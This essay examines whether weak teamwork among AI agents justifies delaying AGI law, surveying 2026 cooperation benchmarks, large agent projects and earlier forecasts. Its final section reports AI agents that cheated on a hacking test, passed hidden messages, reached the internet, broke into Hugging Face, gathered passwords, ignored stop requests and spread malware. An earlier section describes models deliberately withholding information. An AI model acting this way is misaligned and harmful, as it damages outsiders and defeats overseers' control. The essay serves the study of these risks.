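The theorem also applies to people, which is the more basic weakness in using it as evidence about AGI. Two surgeons who can't see each other's hands, or two drivers at a junction, face the same kind of planning problem, which is just as hard in the worst case for them as for machines. People still run hospitals and airports, and an AGI only has to match a person, so the theorem does not show that it would fall short. To show that, researchers would need to compare machines with people on the same tasks.

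### Copies of one model

Many teams of AI agents consist of copies of one model, which changes the problem. Karabulut and Braun (2026) study interchangeable agents in *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs*, where only the number of agents taking each action matters. In their example, 12 agents choose between two actions, and there are 495 ways for eight of them to choose the first and four the second. All 495 have the same effect, so a planner can treat them as a single case.

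The reduction is larger when the planner counts plans instead of actions. With two actions, two observations and two steps, each of the 12 agents has eight possible plans. Listing which agent follows which plan gives 8¹², or about 69 billion, possibilities. Counting how many agents follow each plan leaves 50,388. Karabulut and Braun show that the computation needed for planning then grows only polynomially with the number of agents, as long as there are few kinds of agent. Longer tasks are still a problem because each extra step still multiplies the number of plans available to every agent.

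They do not discuss language models. Copies of a model are interchangeable in their sense only if the copies also have the same tools and equivalent roles, so a copy that can search the web and a copy that can run code count as different kinds of agent.

Copies have also usually learned the same conventions, which may be why the untrained drivers in the ambulance test did so much better than the pair with conflicting training. Hammond and colleagues suggest that models with a common origin may predict each other more easily. That could help even when their interests differ. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agent facing its own copy might reason that the copy will probably make the same choice, so cooperating is better for both. Some decision theorists endorse this reasoning, while others reject it because one agent's choice does not cause the other's.

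However, copying a model does not give the copies the same information. Two copies listening for the tiger would still hear different things. Being identical can even make cooperation harder, for instance when two robots meet in a corridor and both step to the same side. Copies may also have opposing instructions, as when a buyer and a seller use the same model to negotiate a price. And if a team of copies checks its own work, it may miss the mistakes that all the copies tend to make.

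### Whether AGI would need partners

The second step of the argument, that an AGI would need to be able to cooperate, has two possible meanings. The first is that an AGI must be able to work with others because people can. Whether that is true depends partly on how AGI is defined. If an AGI only has to match people at *most* kinds of mental work, a machine that writes software, proves theorems and drafts contracts on its own could qualify even if it worked badly with others. It would not qualify under the 2017 bill's emotional and social test.

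The other possible meaning is that AGI will have to consist of many machines. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes a possible "patchwork AGI", a network of agents that together can do everything an AGI could, although none of them is an AGI. To write a financial report, for example, one agent divides up the work. A second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth runs code to analyze the trends. The first then combines the results. Tomašev and colleagues think cost will encourage such arrangements, because a cheap specialist is often good enough and the best general model is expensive.

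In this scenario, AGI does require coordination. If agents could not find each other, divide up tasks and pass on results, the network would remain a collection of separate tools. Someone who believed AGI could arrive only this way would have good reason to treat coordination failures as a sign that it was distant.

But Tomašev and colleagues present the patchwork as an alternative to a single powerful system, so the cooperation argument has to rule out both. Poor teamwork is no reason to think a single system cannot become an AGI. The patchwork doesn't need perfect teamwork either. An agent that hands out the work and hears back from everyone is much closer to Pynadath and Tambe's single planner than to the separated agents in the theorem. Tomašev and colleagues also expect AI agents to have advantages over human organizations, since a coordinator could talk to every member without layers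 of managers.

The patchwork would be awkward for legislators even if it took a long time to arrive. Most of the thresholds they have considered apply to one model, through its training compute or test results, and a network could become generally capable without any of its models crossing one. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for networks that routinely solve problems no member could solve alone, across enough subjects to count as general intelligence. They add that the change might be gradual, with no clear moment of arrival, or sudden, if someone introduced a much better way of distributing tasks. Their measure is sensible, but an inspector would find it far harder to apply to a network than to test a single model, since the network's members might belong to dozens of companies.

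### From difficulty to distance, and from distance to caution

Even if an AGI had to cooperate, that would not mean AGI was distant. Planning for two agents with partial information is NEXP-complete and will remain so however good machines become at it, because a problem's complexity class never changes. The theorem therefore cannot help predict when AGI will arrive, which requires evidence about how well agents perform and how quickly they are improving.

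Researchers have also long worked on this difficulty. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), by Allan Dafoe and colleagues, sets out a research agenda for building AI systems that help people, machines or mixed groups cooperate. The agenda does not guarantee success, but Hammond and colleagues, who know the obstacles well, think it reasonable to expect coordination failures to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about others.

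The last step of the argument, that lawmakers should be cautious about regulating AGI because it is distant, is no stronger than the earlier ones, because competent institutions take years to build. Distance is a better reason to hold off on detailed rules for machines that nobody can yet describe than on measures such as compulsory testing, which also help to show whether AGI is as distant as estimated. It is no reason to hold off on rules for the agents that companies already sell, since the models that broke into Hugging Face did so without being AGI.

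A modest version of the cooperation argument still holds. If AI agents often fail when they work together, legislators have some reason to doubt forecasts in which large teams of them run companies or laboratories without human help. How much they should doubt these forecasts depends on how recent agents have performed, not on the theorem.

### When the failure is the danger

The argument also assumes that machines are less worrying if they cannot cooperate. Hammond and colleagues give good reasons to doubt this. They divide multi-agent failures into three kinds: miscoordination, where agents with the same goal get in each other's way; conflict, where agents with different goals reach a result that is worse for all of them than another they could have reached; and collusion, where agents cooperate when people need them to compete.

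Miscoordination can hurt people even if every agent works well alone. Both drivers in the ambulance test followed proper rules, but a real patient could have died while they blocked the road. In 2011, two very simple pricing programs on Amazon kept adjusting their prices in response to each other until both listed a biology textbook for $24 million. Nobody had to pay that price, but similar feedback between programs that run a power grid or a stock exchange would be much more serious.

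Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 test of conflict in which language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Each model did better in the short run by taking more, but all of them lost if the resource collapsed. Even the most advanced of the 15 models kept the resource going only 54% of the time. These models are old, and a simulated lake is only a rough guide to how agents would treat a real one. But the incentive to take too much also exists outside the simulation. For example, an AI assistant might book a table at every restaurant in town so that its owner can choose later, which would help its owner but leave fewer tables for everyone else.

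Collusion is the risk with the best evidence from outside the laboratory. Around 2017, many German gas stations began using software that set prices automatically. According to research cited by Hammond and colleagues, profit margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across all markets with any competition. The programs seem to have learned that both stations could earn more if neither cut its prices. Collusion is therefore a demonstrated risk, even with software far less capable than a frontier model.

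Better cooperation between AI agents can also be harmful, as when they collude. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI improves, but they warn that conflict and collusion could get worse. A more capable agent is better at explaining its plans to a partner, but also at driving a hard bargain, making a believable threat or keeping prices high. So legislators cannot judge safety by how well agents cooperate unless they also know the agents' goals and who would be harmed.

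Some legal responses would make sense whether or not AGI is near. Companies mostly test their systems one at a time, but Hammond and colleagues want tests of how agents behave together. Rivals may not want to show each other their unreleased models, so a public testing body could run the tests for both. Regulators could also require a pause when a network of agents behaves strangely, as stock exchanges already stop trading when prices move too fast. But a pause in the wrong place could interrupt something people depend on, and their report doesn't estimate how often this would happen.

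Liability is harder. If neither the developer nor the user of an agent intended a harm or could reasonably have foreseen it, perhaps neither is liable. When several agents cause the harm together, a court must also divide the blame. Hammond and colleagues think that joint and several liability, an existing doctrine that lets a victim recover the full amount from any one of the responsible parties, could help with dividing the blame. But the court must still find somebody responsible, so the doctrine does not help if nobody is liable in the first place. People who would leave AI to existing law therefore have a gap to fill, even without AGI.

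Tomašev and colleagues propose a more ambitious arrangement, in which agents trade with one another in a controlled market. Each agent would carry a digital identity linked to its legal owner. Before taking on important work, it would deposit money that it would forfeit if it behaved maliciously or carelessly. The market would slow down automatically if, for example, transactions between agents suddenly multiplied. Regulation would be only one of four layers of defense, alongside market design, safety standards for each agent, and monitoring.

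Tomašev and colleagues think a network of this kind might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because an inspector can watch transactions between agents but cannot easily follow the reasoning inside one model. This is plausible for agents that trade openly but less convincing for collusion, since, as they note, pricing programs can learn to keep prices high without exchanging messages. The market would also have to be closed enough to contain a dangerous agent and open enough to do useful work, and they accept that nobody yet knows how to design one that is both. They suggest starting with small, narrow markets. Small markets would also let legislators see how well agents from different companies cooperate before anything important depended on it.

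## What recent experiments show about AI agents working together

In 2026, many researchers measured whether AI agents cooperate poorly. They found that two copies of a model with different information usually do worse than one copy with all of it. In the same year, teams of dozens to thousands of agents finished projects that people had expected to take years. The difference seems to depend mostly on how people organize the work and what they train the models to do.

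### Two programmers and one program

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of AI agents on 652 programming tasks. In each task, the agents had to add different features to the same software. The two features were compatible but usually affected the same code. In one task, one agent had to make images editable, which changed the code that saved them, while the other had to add backups to that code. Each agent worked on its own copy of the software, saw only its own assignment and could message its partner at any time. A program then merged the two sets of changes and ran the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent built both features.

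Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, two leading models of late 2025, succeeded on 25% of the tasks, about half the rate of a single agent working alone. MiniMax-M2 showed a similar gap. Two smaller Qwen models lost less by working in pairs, but they also did badly alone.

Messages between the agents reduced conflicts when the program merged their code, but did not make the agents succeed more often. CooperBench attributes 42% of failures to wrong expectations about the partner, 32% to broken commitments and 26% to poor communication. Agents ignored direct questions, or agreed on where their code would connect and then built something else.

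Khatua and colleagues contrast this with human teams, which usually get more done when someone joins. But that is a general observation about teams, and people might also struggle with these tasks if they could not see each other's code. Human programmers normally share their work through a system such as git, which records everyone's changes.

In May, CooperBench (2026) reported a rerun in which the pairs could share their work through git. They succeeded on 51% of tasks, compared with 56% for one agent. A team with a lead agent, a shared task list and a shared notepad reached 61%. Since January, the single agent's rate had risen only slightly while the pairs' rate had doubled, so better programming alone cannot explain the pairs' improvement. Even so, a pair still succeeded less often than one agent and typically finished only 24 seconds sooner.

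*Relic* (2026), which describes a system for organizing agents, has the most useful comparison because it uses the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, throughout. On 47 of the tasks, a single agent succeeded 26 times, an ordinary pair 13 times, and a pair organized by Relic, with no permanent leader, 28 times.

| Test | One agent | Ordinary pair | Organized team |
|---|---|---|---|
| January: GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 50% | 25% | not reported |
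| May: pairs share git | 56% | 51% | 61% |
| September: Claude Opus 4.6, 47 tasks | 55% | 28% | 60% |

The lead of 28 to 26 is too small to show that the organized pair was better than one agent. The drop from 26 to 13 matters more, because a newer model still lost half its successes when it worked in an ordinary pair, and better organization recovered them.

### When each agent knows half the problem

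Programming tests mix two difficulties, writing the code and fitting it together. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, separated them by using 32 kinds of puzzle that one agent can solve easily, such as finding a route across a map. They gave one agent the whole puzzle, then gave two copies of the same model half of it each and let them talk. The "collaboration tax" is the single agent's score minus the pair's score.

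The losses from working together were large, though some loss is to be expected, since two people would probably lose something too. The weakest of the 11 models lost roughly half of their solo score. The strongest, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, lost less. Every model lost most on spatial puzzles, where one wrong step spoils the rest of the route.

Sun and colleagues traced the failures to four habits in the conversations:

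- An agent stated a fact that neither of them had been given.
- It did not ask its partner for the facts it lacked.
- It proposed an answer before combining the two halves.
- Its partner accepted the answer without working it out again.

Adding one instruction against each habit recovered a substantial part of the performance that the agents lost by working together. Because a few sentences could reduce this loss, it is weak evidence of a deep limit on machines.

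*LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, a July study by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), shows how much the result depends on the task. The researchers tested seven models on 180 joint decisions. In some, two agents planned a menu, each knowing only part of what was in the kitchen and what the guests liked. In others, a leader and two workers divided up jobs, each knowing about its own supplies and some of the shared ones. The researchers scored each decision as a percentage of the best possible result, with zero for a plan that broke the rules, and compared the teams with a single agent that had all the information.

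When the guests' tastes were given as numbers, two GPT-5.1 agents scored 96 and the single agent scored 97. When the tastes were given as incomplete descriptions in ordinary language, the pair scored 56 and the single agent 91. The pair produced a valid menu only 60% of the time, but those menus averaged about 93, so most of its drop in score came from failing to settle on a valid menu rather than from choosing a poor one.

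Some teams did better than the single agent. GPT-4.1-mini scored 50 as a team and 41 alone on dividing up jobs, probably because talking gave the agents a chance to notice mistakes. The same model scored 12 as a pair and 95 alone on the numerical menus, so its performance on one task could not be predicted from the other. Wang and colleagues turned off the models' internal reasoning to keep the comparison fair, so the scores probably understate what the better models can do.

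### When helping is free

The agents in these tests share a reward, so each gains by helping. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) studied what agents do when they neither gain nor lose by helping.

In one experiment, ten copies of a model played a game for 20 rounds. Each agent held some of 100 pieces of information and always had two tasks, each of which needed four pieces. A public directory showed who held what. Agents could send a piece for free and keep their own copy, and all agents were instructed to maximize the group's total revenue. The best strategy is simply to ask for what they need, send what others ask for and submit finished tasks at once. A task then takes two rounds, so ten agents with two tasks each should complete about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks in 20 rounds. A program that followed this strategy averaged 204.

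Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time to find out why the AI models fell short. An agent that still does badly is failing to send if the system makes all the requests, and failing to ask or to submit if the system answers them all. The table gives tasks completed as a percentage of the program's 204.

| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Replies automated |
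|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

GPT-4.1-mini mostly could not play the game. OpenAI's o3 reached 95% when the system sent everyone's information automatically, so it could play, but it did badly whenever its copies had to help one another. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini withheld information. They also read 8,807 of the private notes in which agents explained their moves, and found that agents in the weaker groups had often explicitly chosen to hold back. They acknowledge that these notes may be rationalizations.

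The conclusion is less certain for o3-mini. When the agents made their own requests, o3-mini answered 95% of them and completed half the tasks. When the system made the requests automatically, it completed only 17%. Automatic requests should not make an agent that simply refuses to help do any worse. The drop may have come from too many messages, because the system asked every holder for every missing piece in every round.

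Yadav and colleagues found almost no relation between a model's general ability and its result, although eight models are too few to rule one out. Sun and colleagues found that the collaboration tax shrank steadily as models became more capable. The two findings are compatible, because a more capable model may understand its partner better without being more inclined to help when it gains nothing. A small bonus for sharing was enough to get the withholding models to help, and explicit instructions roughly doubled the results of models that had struggled to play. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier.

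### Long tasks in unfamiliar worlds

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi et al., 2026) tested teamwork over much longer periods with ALEM, a survival game in which players explore, mine, trade, build and fight. Some jobs require two or more players to act at the same moment, while others require one player to start and another to finish within a time limit. Players also have specialties, and on the hard setting a player who tries a job outside their own specialty succeeds only 10% of the time. The game changes which jobs need teamwork in every episode, so players cannot memorize a routine.

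The best of 13 language models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, earned 17.5% of the available coordination reward on the game's hard setting. Agents that had practiced the game for a billion steps earned 17.6%. Neither came close to mastering it, but Gemini did about as well as the practiced agents without any practice of its own, using only written rules and what it saw as it played.

Gemini's score is also weak evidence that AI is especially bad at coordination, because Gemini did slightly better on the parts of the game that needed teamwork than on the rest, where it earned only 13.8% of the reward. GPT-5.4's scores are better evidence, at 4.2% for coordination and 11.8% for the rest of the game. Removing the agents' ability to send messages hurt coordination more than removing their memory or reasoning. Teams of different models made more individual progress than teams of copies of one model, but coordinated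 less well.

Three of the researchers played the hard setting for up to two hours. They earned 22.1% of the total reward in 455 moves, whereas Gemini earned 15.4% in games that could last 10,000 moves. This is some evidence that people still coordinate better in a new environment, but it comes from one session played by people who helped design the game.

*CoCoBench* (2026), an August benchmark with newer models, tested teams of agents that plan tasks for simulated bodies. The average success rate fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four. The rates of the strongest models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, stayed comparatively steady as the teams grew, while one small model's rate fell by more than half. Combining everything the agents could see into a single view improved results across the board. Without that view, letting the agents send messages recovered only part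 of the benefit.

### A proof by dozens of agents

In August 2026 a team of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved it in 1995, but a computer can check a proof only after someone rewrites every step in a language such as Lean. Mathematicians expected that to take years. Anthropic reports that dozens of agents working under the researcher Tianyi Peng did it in 11 days, proving about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

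The first attempts failed when the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively, as one would expect from the benchmarks. The project succeeded after Peng moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that he and others had designed. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group behind it, describes the platform's central idea as a single tree of mathematical statements, linked by proofs, that people and agents can work on in parallel.

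Each item on the tree was one statement to prove. An agent could see which statements were still open and choose one. It could then prove that statement by assuming the ones directly below it, which other agents would prove separately. Two agents could therefore work on neighboring parts without editing the same file or knowing how the other's proof worked. Peng occasionally told the agents what to do first, but no human wrote any of the mathematics or any Lean code beyond the one-line goal.

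Lean rejects invalid proofs, but it cannot detect that the statement an agent is trying to prove is false, so other agents usually checked a statement before anyone worked on it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes several of these checks. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma by argument alone, and another found a counterexample by computing a case. The first agent reported its own mistake, and no agent had spent time trying to prove the lemma. In Sun and colleagues' puzzles, by contrast, partners accepted answers without checking them.

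The platform had checked each proof separately, so the team still had to show that the proofs fitted together. The next morning it recompiled all 29,511 theorems, and a day later it built them as one project. Two independent checking programs accepted the result.

This was impressive teamwork, but the platform had removed much of the need for coordination, and the agents duplicated work as a result. About a fifth of the lines in the proof files are exact copies of material elsewhere in the project, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. Repetition hardly matters in a proof, since it doesn't make the proof less correct, but it makes a program harder to maintain because the same fault has to be fixed in every copy.

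### Other large teams

Later projects have been larger or faster. In October, the company Axiom Math announced that dozens of agents directed by its staff had formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of about 15,000 pages, in 24 days. According to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026), a team of 1,000 agents running Fable 5.2 formalized Fermat's Last Theorem again in 30 hours. That is about nine times as fast as in August, but both the model and the size of the team had changed, so the speedup cannot be attributed to teamwork alone.

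The same report describes a project outside mathematics. An Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to build a prototype operating system from an empty folder. Fable coordinated more than 1,000 other agents, which wrote, tested and reviewed code for eight days, and the system starts up on a laptop. The project is closer to ordinary office work than proving a theorem is, because no program can confirm that an operating system is correct the way Lean confirms a theorem. But tests can catch many faults, and one agent directed the others.

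Putting one agent in charge also works on a smaller scale. When Fable 5 planned web research and handed the searches to a cheaper model, Sonnet 5, the team achieved 96% of Fable 5's performance working alone at 46% of the cost, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost*.

These projects show that large teams of agents can finish difficult work, but they are weaker evidence of how often that happens, because companies choose which successes to announce. None of these accounts compares the team with a single agent given the same computing power and enough time. The benchmarks include that comparison but use small tasks, so neither kind of evidence can replace the other.

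### Teams without a manager

A leader, a common plan and automatic checks explain most of the difference between the projects and the benchmarks, but not the attack on Hugging Face in July. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part, forming teams and dividing up the work without anyone telling them to. Some gave up their own progress to help the group.

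Noam Brown, who works on this at OpenAI, says the company now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools to send messages and encourages them to reach goals together. Its earlier reasoning models had learned to reason alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. He called the new behavior "a very difficult thing to train".

His account changes how to interpret the benchmark results. Most of the models tested had probably had little practice working with others. If so, their failures reflect a gap in their training and are weak evidence about what machines can learn. However, nobody has published a success rate for OpenAI's newly trained teams on tests like CooperBench, and the successful attack is a single case in which the agents all came from one company and shared a goal.

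### What extra agents add

Even when agents cooperate well, each additional one contributes less. Understanding AI reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, the largest gain came from going from one agent to ten. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time, so the extra agents mainly made the work faster.

Toby Ord of Oxford University has estimated how much AI agents slow each other down when they work together. Economists often assume that a team's output is proportional to the number of workers raised to a power λ. If λ is 1, ten times as many workers do ten times as much in the same period. Ord puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, so ten times as many agents would do three to five times as much. Economists' estimates for human teams are similar, so by this measure the agents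 cooperate about as efficiently as people do.

The most famous result from AI agents working together in 2026 may have owed little to their collaboration. In September, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. Naam reports in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that the effort used about 10,000 agents over 88 hours. But Brown said that using many agents deserved less than 10% of the credit, because the model itself was so strong. He also did not know whether 1,000 agents would have been enough, since OpenAI had not paid for that experiment.

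Naam concludes that adding agents helps much more with speed than with harder problems, and that even a billion copies of today's models might make few new conceptual breakthroughs. A September study by Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley suggests otherwise. Teams of agents beat single agents on some tests even when the single agents had plenty of time, and every agent that tried one of the tasks alone failed. Understanding AI rightly treats the question as open, because the study covers only a few examples.

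### What the premise can still claim

The evidence against machine cooperation is also older than it looks, because the five studies behind it all appeared before GPT-6 Astra came out in September and Claude Fable 5.2 in November. CooperBench first tested models from 2025, and its best-documented retest went up to Claude Opus 4.6. Yadav and colleagues tested nothing newer than GPT-5-mini, and Wang and colleagues' best-known model was GPT-5.1. Sun and colleagues included DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5, and the strongest models in ALEM were Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. CoCoBench tested the most recent set of models, and the strongest of them coped best with larger teams.

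As of December 2026, someone arguing from poor cooperation can therefore say that AI agents with different information, no leader and no shared record of the work often do worse together than one agent that has all the information, and that researchers have not yet shown that the newest models are free of this problem. The claim is strongest for agents that different companies built or that serve different owners, because the successful projects used one developer's models and gave every agent the same goal, and ALEM's teams of different models coordinated worse than its teams of copies of one model.

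Machines can now cooperate on long and difficult work. Almost none of these studies gave people the same tasks, so there is no good evidence that machines are worse at it than people. Forecasts in which millions of agents run a laboratory still deserve some doubt, but the better reason for it is that each extra agent adds less than the one before, as each extra employee does.

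## How well present limits have predicted later AI

Poor teamwork among AI agents was a well-documented limit in January 2026. By November it held only under narrower conditions, so anyone who had used it to argue for postponing a law would have needed a new argument within the year. The same could happen to any argument that lawmakers can wait because AI cannot yet do something, since it depends on the limit lasting longer than a legislature needs to act. Nobody can check in advance whether a limit will last that long, but people made many such judgments in 2018 that can now be compared with what followed.

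### What people expected in 2018

Rachel Lomasky, a machine-learning researcher, wrote in April 2018 that she saw "no pressing need" to settle the details of public policy on robots. She was contributing to a debate about robot citizenship on Cato Unbound, the Cato Institute's online journal. A month later, in the journal's *AI May Teach Us Many Lessons… When It Arrives*, she called it "far too soon to begin forming policy on AI". She meant policy on general intelligence, since she also wanted people to start auditing training data for bias immediately. Ryan Calo, another contributor, thought the questions raised by a genuine AI were at least a century away.

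Lomasky had good evidence of AI's limits at the time. A Google network had needed 16,000 processors to learn to identify cat videos, and it was right less than 75% of the time. Systems also performed much worse after small changes to a task. A chess program would fail if the aim became to lose the king, a variant a human player can learn in minutes. She also doubted that backpropagation, the method by which neural networks learn from their errors, would ever produce general intelligence.

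Language models still have some of those limits, since they learn by backpropagation and need enormous numbers of examples. Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro, without any practice, did about as well at teamwork in the survival game ALEM as agents trained on the game. Lomasky correctly described how the systems learned but overestimated how much that would hold them back.

Ana Santos Rutschman, then at DePaul University's law centers, wrote in The Conversation that superhuman AI was "at best decades away, if it ever happens at all". She meant AI that matches human intelligence and then keeps improving without our help. Her forecast has not failed, since two decades will not have passed until 2038. But she cited only a long-running Stanford study that had found no "imminent threat", and that finding is weak evidence about later decades. She did not use the forecast to oppose regulation, and wrote approvingly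 of Stephen Hawking's calls for restraint.

### Rodney Brooks's list

The roboticist Rodney Brooks provides a better test because he named specific abilities and has graded his forecasts every year since. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today*, also from 2018, he listed seven things AI could hardly do: perceive the world as people do, handle objects, read a book, diagnose and repair things, relate behavior to maps, write or debug a program, and bond with humans.

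Brooks was most dismissive about programming, writing that AI able to read and improve computer code was "not even in the same galaxy". As an example, he wrote a short routine that reverses a list and replaced every meaningful name in it with a single letter. One colleague worked out what it did by reasoning on paper, and another got part of the way by running it. Brooks was confident that no AI could work it out, because if one could, every programmer would already be using it. He thought this mattered for superintelligence because a machine that does not understand its own code cannot improve itself by rewriting it.

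Programmers do now use such tools. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) acknowledged real progress in coding assistants but called it a narrow use. By July 2026, OpenAI's models were finding unknown flaws in complex software written by others, which takes far more understanding than his list routine. He had also been "supremely confident" that AI would need more than fifty years to earn an MIT degree. No AI has earned one, but GPT-6 Astra's results in mathematics make fifty years look much too long.

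Brooks was right about robots. He had complained that robot hands kept the same two-fingered design from 1977 to 2017, and progress since then has been slow. In January he knew of no laboratory robot that could find its way around a cluttered home with even one step in it. He had also predicted that before 2028 no company would deploy a robot that could help elderly people with several physical tasks, or one that could carry a package from a van through the front door. In the middle of the year, having seen almost no progress on either, he declared both forecasts correct 18 months early in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

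He judges that he was "a little too optimistic" overall. But his tables of dated forecasts have no entry for programming or the MIT degree, so his clearest mistakes do not count against him. Most of the entries are also forecasts that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. Such a forecast is wrong only if the thing happens sooner, and it counts as correct if the thing never happens. The scorecards are therefore more useful for identifying promoters who promised too much than skeptics who expected too little.

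Brooks predicted that the next big thing in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027 and would come from work already published. He was right on both counts, but he did not foresee that it would be language models. The paper behind them had appeared in June 2017, six months before members of Congress introduced the bill that called AGI "notional".

### Forecasts that came too early

Promoters' forecasts about self-driving cars have been less accurate than skeptics' forecasts about software. Brooks keeps a list of 20 forecasts about self-driving cars that were circulating in 2017, mostly from company executives. Eighteen had target dates of 2025 or earlier, and none of those came true, even late.

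Waymo's taxis look like an exception. Brooks had expected no driverless taxi service with free choice of pickup and drop-off points in a major US city before 2032, but Waymo offered what looked like one in San Francisco about eight years earlier. Whether he was wrong depends on whether a car counts as driverless if it sometimes requests help from remote staff, as Waymo's cars do. When a power cut put out the city's traffic lights on December 20, 2025, many of the cars sent requests for staff to confirm that they could proceed. The volume of requests caused a backlog, and waiting cars blocked intersections.

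Lomasky cited an older prediction, published in a medical journal in 1966, that a computer system could treat several hundred psychiatric patients an hour. She wrote that fifty years later, the apps that did anything similar were little more than toys.

| Forecast | Position in December 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Car executives and others, 2017: 18 forecasts for 2025 or earlier | None came true | Expected too soon |
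| Brooks, 2018: AI that can program is extremely far off | Agents write and attack complex software | Expected too late |
| Brooks, 2018: no general care robot for the elderly before 2028 | No robot is close | Almost certainly right |
| Brooks, 2018: no fully flexible driverless taxi before 2032 | Waymo has one, with remote human help | Disputed |
| Rutschman, 2018: superhuman AI is decades away at best | Not yet due | Open |

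These forecasts are too few to yield an error rate, and memorable forecasts may not be typical, but the pattern makes sense. A robot taxi has to cope with streets, satisfy regulators and earn money, and a care robot has to hold a frail person without hurting them. A model that learns to break into a network needs only a computer. Brooks himself warns against assuming that research, deployment and economic change all move at the same speed. The long wait for driverless cars is therefore a good reason to doubt that AGI will transform the economy quickly, but not to expect a long wait for dangers that involve only software.

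### Models that left their tests

At the start of 2026, the public knew of no AI model that had left a test and attacked strangers' computers, so the danger was still speculative. During the year, four companies confirmed that it had happened.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the longer episode that ended with the company's breach of Hugging Face in July. During training in May, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart began leaving one another messages, and they soon found a way onto the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the managers who responded when the agents caused an outage in early July did not know how much it mattered. They repaired the system and resumed testing, and within days the agents had a new message board. By the time a security alert exposed them on July 19, the agents had broken into Hugging Face and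 were taking over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

The agents were trying to cheat on a hacking test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed during the incident were among those 198. Most of the agents already had the right answer but wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found it, so the break-ins did not raise their scores.

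Some agents then drifted from their tasks and began collecting access and passwords that might be useful to the group, the kind of behavior Stuart Russell had warned the Senate about. But the agents also got in one another's way and ignored requests to stop, so they were far from scheming as a single mind.

Anthropic has reported four incidents of its own, covering seven test runs. The prompts told its models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them. They responded in different ways:

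- Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that it was allowed to attack.
- An unreleased research model stopped when it realized that its target was real. When Anthropic reran the test from various points, however, the model usually carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library, from which 15 systems installed it. It kept describing the internet as a simulation, and stronger hints to the contrary did not change its behavior. Only unambiguous evidence did.

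Anthropic at first treated these cases mainly as operational failures, but after more analysis it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. In a simulated replay, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

Other cases followed or came to light that summer. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on August 4 that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during a test in which it was supposed to have internet access. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) covered the incidents at Meta and Google.

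Limited loss of control is therefore a demonstrated risk. Models crossed boundaries that people had set, harmed outsiders, and in OpenAI's case carried on for weeks before anyone who could stop them understood what was happening. But people did stop them, by ending the test runs and locking the main model away. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned task. OpenAI's agents did coordinate, but neither company has described a model that resisted being shut down or pursued a lasting plan of its own.

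The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic also occurred in hacking tests with reduced safeguards, so they are weak evidence of how an AI office assistant would behave. They are much better evidence of what could happen inside an AI company, where a more dangerous system would probably appear first.

### A network that was supposed to hold

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced in December 2025 that an AI model had completed an expert-level hacking task for the first time that year (*Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*). The length of some hacking tasks that models could finish alone was doubling about every eight months. In April 2026, a model became the first to complete the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company.

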